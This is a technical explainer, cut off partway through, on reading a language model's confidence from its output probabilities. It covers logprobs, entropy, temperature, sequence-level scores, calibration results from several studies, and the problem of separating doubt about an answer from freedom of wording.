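# Reading a generative model's confidence from its output probabilities

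## What the output distribution is and what its width means

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1, and together they are the model's output distribution for that step. The distribution is narrow when one token has nearly all the probability and wide when many tokens share it.

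A model has to compute this distribution to write anything, so measuring confidence from it takes almost no extra computation. Developers already use it this way. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for users of Google's Gemini models, suggests accepting an automatic classification only when its probability passes some level, such as 90%, and flagging close calls for a person to check. But the distribution covers the next token, while the reader wants to know whether the answer is true. The central question of the subject is whether, and when, a probability for the next token can serve as a probability that the answer is true.

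### From scores to probabilities

In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. A single word of an answer can therefore involve several distributions, one for each token.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total:

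pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model has to continue the words "The capital of Australia is" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens (real ones often hold more than 100,000). The logits are 4 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". Raising e to these powers gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

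The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A token is always about 2.7 times as probable as one whose logit is one point lower, so "Canberra", two points above "Sydney", is about 7.4 times as probable.

### Picking a token and repeating

To produce text, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

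Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token from the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, is more common. In the Australian example, a greedy system would write "Canberra" every time, while a system that samples from the same distribution would name one of the other two cities in about one run out of six.

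The model conditions each new distribution on the text so far, including what it has just written. In the textbook's running example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This affects how to read confidence from the later tokens of an answer. If a model picks the wrong first name for an author, it may still give the surname that goes with that first name a probability close to 1.

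### Logprobs and entropy

Programming interfaces usually return a logprob, the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and any lower probability has a negative logprob. The three cities have logprobs of about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, with the same gaps between them as between their logits. Raising e to the power of the logprob gives the probability.

In an example from Dong, a model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. This distribution is very narrow, even though many readers would call the sentence mildly negative.

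A logprob describes one token. Entropy describes the spread of the whole distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two tokens, as with a fair coin, and 1.58 bits for three. In the example, "Canberra" contributes 0.21 bits, "Sydney" 0.36 and "Melbourne" 0.19, for a total of 0.76. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is a more intuitive figure and is about 1.7 here.

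The top probability is often enough, but it can miss large differences in how the rest of the probability is spread. For example, a distribution split evenly between two tokens has the same top probability as one that gives one token 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each. The entropy is 1 bit for the even split and 3.8 bits for the other.

Logprobs use the natural logarithm, so an entropy computed directly from them must be divided by 0.693 to give bits. Services that return logprobs at all return them only for the most probable tokens. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) could get the top 20 from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they assigned the remaining probability to one extra token labelled "other". This ignores how that probability is spread across the remaining tokens, so the entropy they computed is, as they note, probably a slight underestimate.

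### Temperature

Most systems let the user or developer change the spread with a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits and widens the distribution, and a lower one stretches the gaps and narrows it. For the three cities:

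| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.31 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so decoding becomes greedy. At the other extreme, Jurafsky and Martin give an example with T = 100 in which each word in a four-word vocabulary has a probability of 0.25.

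Every column of the table uses the same network, prompt and logits, and the tokens stay in the same order. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the entropy from 0.76 to 1.31 bits without changing what the network has learned about Australia. A raw figure for spread therefore means little without the temperature at which it was calculated, and that may differ from the temperature used to generate the text. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, by default returns logprobs from before the temperature adjustment. At T = 2 it would report −0.17 for "Canberra", a probability of 0.84, although it had sampled that token with a probability of 0.63.

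OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a set of worked examples for programmers, shows something similar. The code sets the temperature to 0, at which the adjusted distribution would put all the probability on one token, but the interface returned splits such as 56% against 44%. This is more useful for measuring confidence, because the figures don't depend on a temperature chosen for style.

### Where the logits come from

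A network of this kind has many layers, each of which computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position. A final step converts the last layer's hidden state into the logits, so whatever determines the width of the distribution must already be in that vector.

Training sets the numbers that the network uses in these computations. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. It is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on GPT in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced another request of the same kind, about the theory of gravity. That output is a reasonable guess about what comes next in a list of such requests.

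Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on judgments about which of two answers is better, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs on problems with checkable solutions. A reasoning model is post-trained to write out a long chain of working before its answer, so the output distribution at the answer depends on everything in that working.

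### The next token and the true answer

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated model's answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Softmax does not calibrate a model, because it turns any list of scores, even random ones, into positive numbers that add up to 1. Entropy doesn't show whether the most probable answer is right, because it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. If "Sydney" had the logit of 4 and "Canberra" the 2, the entropy would still be 0.76 bits, but the most probable answer would be wrong.

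In a small demonstration, OpenAI gave a model a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the text held enough information to answer each of four questions. For two of them, the text had only part of what was needed. The model answered "False" (not enough information) with a probability of 99.14% for the question of whether Lovelace collaborated with Charles Dickens, and "True" with 99.59% for the question of what concepts she built with Charles Babbage. OpenAI notes that such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not its correctness. Four questions are only an illustration, but they show that a distribution can be just as narrow on a debatable judgment as on an easy one.

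The distribution's width can also mislead, because it can reflect different ways to word the same answer. If you ask a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the first token is likely to be "Charles", or perhaps "The", as Jurafsky and Martin observe. A model that splits its probability between those two tokens may have no uncertainty about the answer, since both can begin a sentence that names Darwin. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* makes the general point that a token's probability mixes variation in language with uncertainty about meaning.

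An autocomplete experiment by OpenAI seems to me<br>

to show the same effect. The model had to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV show", and its distribution was an exact tie, with 49.25% on "is" and 49.25% on "My". OpenAI reads the low confidence as a sign that nobody could know what the user was about to type. But "My" is the word the sentence starts with, so the tie was presumably between carrying on from where the user stopped and writing the sentence out again from the beginning. Neither option has anything to do with television.

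The distribution describes the model's own next output. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to carry out each of ten random tasks, such as flipping a coin or rolling a die, five times with a plain prompt and five times with one that specified a fair or random choice. Every response was a valid outcome. On the coin flip, both models answered "heads" all ten times. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of almost exactly 1 with the plain prompt and 0.999 with the prompt that specified a fair coin. The entropy was below 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. With the plain prompt for a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96. These probabilities are good predictions of what GPT-4.1 will write but very poor predictions of how a coin or a die will land.

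### Other generative models

Some image and audio models also generate token by token. They represent a picture or recording as a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook and predict the entries one at a time, so they have logits, a temperature and an entropy at every step, as a language model does. Image diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it in stages across the whole picture. They never pick a token from a list, so there are no per-token probabilities to read. The usual substitute is to generate several outputs from the same prompt, each from different starting noise, and measure how much they vary.

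## Turning token probabilities into one score for an answer

A model produces an output distribution for each token of an answer, but a program that has to accept or reject the whole answer needs one number. Many methods can compute that number from a single response, and they can indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer.

Take the question "Who wrote *Wuthering Heights*?" and the response "By Emily Brontë". Suppose each word is one token and the model gave probability only to these options:

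| Position | Chosen token | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By (0.9) | The (0.1) |
| 2 | Emily (0.5) | Charlotte (0.4), Anne (0.1) |
| 3 | Brontë (0.95) | Bronte (0.05) |

Only the uncertainty at the second token is about the fact. The alternatives at the other two positions are a different way to start the sentence and a different spelling.

### Scores from the chosen tokens

The simplest score is the product of the token probabilities:

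P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would write exactly those tokens when sampling at temperature 1. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the product is 0.43. Programmers usually add up the logprobs and convert the total to a probability at the end, because a product of hundreds of probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. The product penalises long answers, even when each token is very likely. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a product of only 0.37.

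Length-normalised probability corrects for this by taking the nth root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

L = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In the example, L, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is 0.75. Its inverse, 1.33, is the perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Unlike the product, L is not the probability of any event. Some researchers use the ordinary average instead, which is 0.78 here and is less sensitive to a single low value. If "Emily" had a probability of only 0.01, the ordinary average would still be 0.62, while L would drop to 0.20.

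The lowest token probability, min(p₁, …, pₙ), is 0.5. It reflects the weakest point anywhere in an answer, but it doesn't distinguish doubt about a fact from a choice of words. If the model had sampled "The" as its first word, the score would have been at most 0.1, whatever came next. Long answers also tend to score lower, because they have more chances to include an unlikely token. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a compromise, the average probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens.

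### Scores from the rest of the distribution

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens at a position. The margins in the example are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.6. A margin shows near ties well but leaves out every token below the top two. If "Charlotte" and "Anne" each had a probability of 0.25, the margin at "Emily" would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, suggesting more confidence, but the entropy would also rise, from 1.36 to 1.5 bits, suggesting less.

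The entropies of the three distributions are 0.47, 1.36 and 0.29 bits. Their mean, 0.71, describes the whole response, and their maximum, 1.36, describes its most uncertain position. Unlike the scores above, both are higher when the model is less certain. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, returns the mean entropy without reversing its sign (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*), so a user has to reverse it before comparing it with a probability.

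When a service returns only the K most probable tokens, a common solution is to rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, compute their entropy H, divide by the highest value it could have, and subtract the result from 1:

N = 1 − H / log K

This score, sometimes called negentropy, is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all K tokens are equally likely. Its value depends heavily on K, so a threshold chosen for one K won't work for another. At "Emily" it is 0.14 for K = 3, 0.69 for K = 20 and 0.80 for K = 100, although the distribution is the same each time. The additional tokens have zero probability, so they add nothing to the entropy, but they raise the maximum it is divided by.

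First-token confidence is the value of N at the first token that carries the answer. In the example, with K = 100, it is 0.80 if the software selects "Emily" as that token, but would be 0.93 if it selected "By".

### How filler changes the verdict

Now suppose the model writes "The novel Wuthering Heights was written by Emily Brontë." This adds seven tokens, counting the full stop. Each added token has a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on one alternative, and the other three distributions are unchanged.

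| Score | "By Emily Brontë" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average margin | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Maximum entropy (bits) | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| First-token confidence at "Emily" (K = 100) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model's uncertainty about Emily and Charlotte is the same in both versions, but a program that accepts answers with a length-normalised probability above 0.9 would reject the short version and accept the long one. With 97 filler tokens instead of seven, the length-normalised probability would be 0.98 and the product 0.16.

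The scores can also rank two answers differently. An answer with three tokens at 0.75 has almost the same product and length-normalised probability as "By Emily Brontë", but its lowest token probability is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for "By Emily Brontë". Which ranking is better depends on whether errors tend to come from one low-probability token or from uncertainty throughout the answer, which has to be tested.

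### What the comparisons found

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure a score's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Code has a lot of filler, because the rules of a programming language determine many of the tokens. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested scores on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, with three Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and an SQL query if its output matched that of a reference solution. Of the scores that need only one response, the lowest negentropy at any token performed best in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language.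 Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 for Python, 0.63 to 0.67 for Java and 0.62 to 0.71 for SQL.

For some models, scores that average over all tokens did much worse than scores that take the lowest value at any token. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs, length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.58 and the average margin 0.55, while the lowest token probability had 0.76 and the lowest negentropy 0.77. We would expect this if a program's errors show up at a few tokens among hundreds of routine ones. In most cases, even the best of these scores did worse than methods that generate ten more programs and check whether they do the same thing.

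The same experiment shows why discrimination and calibration need separate tests. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs, length-normalised probability had a good ECE of 0.015, while the lowest negentropy had a very poor one of 0.538. But the model solved 91% of the problems, so giving every program a score of 0.91 would have produced an ECE of zero without helping to find the incorrect ones. The lowest negentropy is clearly better for deciding which programs to review. Its values can be corrected afterwards with labelled examples, whereas a poor ranking is much harder to correct that way.

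For short factual answers, the probabilities at one token position may be enough to score the answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence with K = 100 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared it with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that have the same meaning as the original answer.

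| | First-token confidence (AUROC) | Semantic agreement (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 |
| Overall | 0.820 | 0.793 |

The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly equal. But first-token confidence needs one response instead of eleven. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests they mostly measure the same uncertainty.

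They did not test length-normalised probability or the lowest token probability, so the results don't show that the first token is the best one to use. Their software skips only spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", so in the Brontë example it would treat "By" as the first token of the answer. A prompt that asks for the name alone avoids this problem.

A third option is to combine an average with an extreme. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose the Calibrated Entropy Score. It starts from a reference collection of token entropies taken from earlier answers, ideally ones known to be correct. F(x) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than x, and the score is

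CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

If 80% of the reference entropies were below the example's mean of 0.71 bits and 95% were below its maximum of 1.36 bits, the score would be √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. A high score suggests that the answer may be unreliable.

Mean entropy leaves out useful information about whether an answer is right. Villani and colleagues collected 500 responses from each of ten models on each of eight question-answering datasets. Even after they removed the difference in mean entropy, the entropies of right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions in all 80 model-dataset combinations.

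The practical gain was small, however. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the score had a higher AUROC than mean entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons, by at most 0.021. On the arithmetic dataset GSM8K, for example, AUROC rose from 0.668 to 0.685 for Llama but fell from 0.682 to 0.669 for GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues also used the same responses to build the reference collection and to test the score. They warn that the score is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens, which makes it a poor fit for many of the questions where first-token confidence works well.

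### Why the final answer of a reasoning model looks certain

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. By then its reasoning usually points to one result, which the model only has to repeat. The probability of the answer tokens therefore mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and the two nearly always agree, even when the reasoning is wrong.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared scores over the whole response with scores over the answer tokens alone. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP. For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the answer-token scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 on GSM8K, 0.190 on GSMHard and 0.028 on SVAMP. The model's error rates were 4.2%,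 19.0% and 2.8%. The ECE matches the error rate on each set, as happens when a score is close to 1 for every answer, right or wrong.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the mechanism in a small experiment with models that answer questions about images. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do so again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation. The probability of the answer rose from noticeably below 1 the first time to almost exactly 1 the second time. This can happen even if the answer doesn't appear word for word in the reasoning, as long as the reasoning leads up to it. On one set of image questions, wrong answers also tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

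A model can become confident in its answer long before it finishes its working. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked a model's confidence in its eventual answer after each step of its working, on a scale from 0 (the level with no working) to 1 (the level with all of it). Most values were near 0 or 1, and in most cases a single sentence caused the jump. On average, that sentence came after 13 to 23% of the working for one Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

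The useful signal is more likely to be in the worked steps than in the answer tokens. When Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the curves for right and wrong responses began together and then separated, rising for right ones and falling for wrong ones, with no single token responsible for the gap. The ordinary average over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either answer-token score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the geometric mean did in 13. On GSM8K, Llama's ECE was 0.053 with the ordinary average and 0.166 with the average over answer tokens.

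These results are about calibration, though, which can be misleading, as the Python example shows. Llama's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, where the ordinary average had an ECE of 0.457. That accuracy and ECE imply an average score of about 0.8, almost the same as on GSM8K. The score was well calibrated on GSM8K largely because its usual level happened to be close to the model's accuracy there. The geometric mean had a lower ECE on GSMHard for all five models, probably because it gives more weight to the occasional improbable step, but its ECE for Llama was still 0.320.

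### Deep Think with Confidence

A system can use the signal in the working to compare many attempts at the same question. In majority voting, it samples many chains of working and returns the most common final answer. This raises accuracy but takes a lot of computation, and it counts every chain equally, even those with careless reasoning. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to decide which chains should count.

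Their confidence at one token is the negative average logprob of the k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

This average measures confidence because improbable tokens have large negative logprobs. If the top token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 must have very little, and their negative logprobs raise the average. With k = 3, the distribution at "Emily" (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) gives 1.30, and a narrower distribution (0.98, 0.01 and 0.01) gives 3.08.

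The method then averages C over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. An average over the entire chain could hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down, whereas a window shows it. Fu and colleagues turn the windows into one score per chain in several ways:

- the lowest window average
- the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages
- the average over the last 2,048 tokens, which they call tail confidence

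The system keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the chains and weights each remaining vote by the chain's confidence.

When all 512 chains per question were run to completion, filtering helped DeepSeek-8B, the smallest of the three models, much more than it helped the other two. The table compares a plain majority vote with a weighted vote among the top 10% of chains by tail confidence, on two mathematics competitions from 2025.

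| Model | Competition | Single chain | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem equals 3.3 percentage points. The best-known result, the rise from 97.0% to 99.9%, is less than one problem, while DeepSeek's gain on HMMT is about four. The drop for gpt-oss-120b on HMMT shows the main danger of strict filtering. If a model's most confident chains share the same mistake, removing the other chains removes the right answer. Keeping 90% of the chains avoided that loss but gave up most of the gains.

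A second version saves computation by stopping weak chains early. It first completes 16 chains and uses their lowest window averages to set a threshold. It then abandons any new chain whose current window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. The strict setting used 44 to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 chains on four mathematics competitions. The largest saving, 84.7%, was for gpt-oss-120b on AIME, where accuracy was 97.9%. The 99.9% result needed all 512 chains. Some of the saving comes from stopping when the votes agree, which doesn't require token probabilities.

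A later test raises the question of what the lowest window average really measures. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Shorter chains are more often correct, so Mallappa compared the score with a simple preference for the shortest chain. The AUROCs here compare right and wrong chains for the same problem:

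| | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once length was accounted for, the score did no better than chance, because confidence drifts slowly up and down over thousands of tokens and a longer chain has more opportunities to reach a low point. Mallappa confirmed this within single chains. As the part of a MATH500 chain being scored grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps every value, reduced that drop to 0.15.

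Early stopping did not help in this test either. With half the compute of 16 full chains, sampling fewer chains scored 90.0% on MATH500, while the best stopping rule scored 88.4%. But the model was tiny, the problems were fairly easy, and many chains were shorter than a single window. Mallappa does not conclude that the method fails for the larger models and harder problems that Fu and colleagues used. Still, the results give anyone who adopts the method reason to check whether choosing short chains works just as well.

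The evidence outside mathematics is more limited. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied the method to models that carry out tasks on websites. On one benchmark, the best variant completed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

### Choosing a score

| Task | Score to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one label from a list | Probability of the label, or the margin to find close calls | Labels that begin with the same token |
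| Short factual answer | First-token confidence | Opening words such as "By" or "The" |
| Factual answer of ten tokens or more | Mean and maximum entropy, separately or combined in the Calibrated Entropy Score | Filler, which lowers the mean |
| Program or database query | Lowest negentropy at any token | Poor calibration, and weaker results for Java and SQL |
| Worked solution to a mathematics problem | Length-normalised probability over the whole response | Overconfidence on hard problems |
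| Many chains of working for one question | Majority vote, then filtering by tail confidence | Confident chains that share a mistake, and the effect of length |

None of these comparisons covers long free text, such as a report with dozens of claims, where one score for the whole response would be a poor measure of confidence in any particular claim.

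## Separating doubt about the answer from freedom of wording

A wide output distribution can have several causes, and only some of them are reasons to distrust the answer. In the answer "By Emily Brontë", for example, only the uncertainty at "Emily" was about who the author was, and the rest was about wording. A distribution can also be wide because a question has several right answers or because the outcome is random. A score computed from token probabilities doesn't distinguish between these causes.

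### Many wordings for one answer

A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so the different ways to write an answer share that answer's probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this effect in multiple-choice tests, where a program takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give a lot of probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which can end up below "Puddle". Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

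Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:".

score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral phrase)

Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.010 after the question and 0.002 after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.004 and 0.0001. "Puddle" has the higher raw probability, but dividing the first number by the second gives it a score of 5, compared with 40 for "Whirlpool bath". An unusual wording lowers both probabilities, so the division mostly cancels its effect.

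Compared with using raw probability, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, which also contains science questions.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings can't change which option wins if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the strings outside the list have at most 0.15 in total, which is less than the gap of 0.35. Even then, the entropy over strings can overstate the doubt about the answer.

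### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a model answers "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" 20 times, with 6 answers of acetaminophen, 12 of ibuprofen and 2 wrong ones. It is right 90% of the time, but only 30% of the samples agree with the answer "acetaminophen". This example comes from Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. Questions on the same subject used the same templates and differed only in details such as the range of years, which kept their difficulty similar. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

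| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement among samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |

Accuracy rose as confidence fell. Between questions with one right answer and questions with six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for this model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger models alternate among more right answers because they have learned more of them.

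One method, P(True), was less sensitive to the number of right answers. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. Its score fell only from 79.2% to 75.4%, although it was generally worse at ranking answers than the best sampling methods. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers, so that acetaminophen and ibuprofen both count towards confidence. The sum can also be high when the probability is split between a right answer and a wrong one, but they report that the method still worked well on questions with a single right answer.

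### Random outcomes

For a fair die, the correct distribution over the six faces has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and more knowledge would not narrow it. A model that produces a narrower distribution is therefore wrong. Toney-Wails and Wails found that GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.92 even when the prompt specified a fair die, and its distribution had an entropy of 0.45 bits.

Asking GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model for a random choice in rock-paper-scissors made their output distributions narrower. GPT-4.1's entropy fell from 1.29 to 0.66 bits and the DeepSeek model's from 0.5 to 0.15, compared with 1.58 for an even choice among the three moves. Treating narrowness as confidence would put these answers among the models' most reliable.

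### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. More data or better training can reduce only the epistemic kind. The distinction depends on what one treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss is normally considered aleatoric, but that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance.

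Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both for a question with a true distribution p* over its answers and a model that gives the distribution p:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the epistemic part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σᵢ p*ᵢ log₂(p*ᵢ / pᵢ)

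It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If the question is how a fair coin will land, the true distribution is the same, so there is 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. If only one of the answers is right, the true distribution gives it a probability of 1, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. The model's distribution is identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can tell them apart. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every distribution a model could give.

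Entropy works well on ordinary trivia questions because they have only one right answer. The epistemic uncertainty is then −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit, so a wide distribution over answers always means that the model doesn't know the right one. A narrow distribution may be concentrated on a wrong answer, but a model that performs well on average can't make that mistake often, so a narrow distribution makes it likely that the model knows the answer.

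Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods on questions with several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often the relevant facts appear together in text. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The methods were close to random at detecting epistemic uncertainty on these questions.

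This result depends on a strict definition of ignorance. Suppose Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, and a model gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01. By this measure, the model has about 1.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty, more than a model split evenly between a right and a wrong answer. The test therefore measures whether a model matches the frequencies in text, which matters less to someone who only needs one correct name.

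Some questions have several answers because they are unclear, and a system can separate this ambiguity from the model's lack of knowledge by clarifying the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the model's answers to them. For "Who won the World Cup?", the versions might name different sports and years. Disagreement between the versions' answers indicates that the question is ambiguous, while uncertainty that remains within each version suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

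### Computing entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by measuring the spread over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too.
3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

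The formula is the usual one for entropy, with a sum over meanings c:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c)

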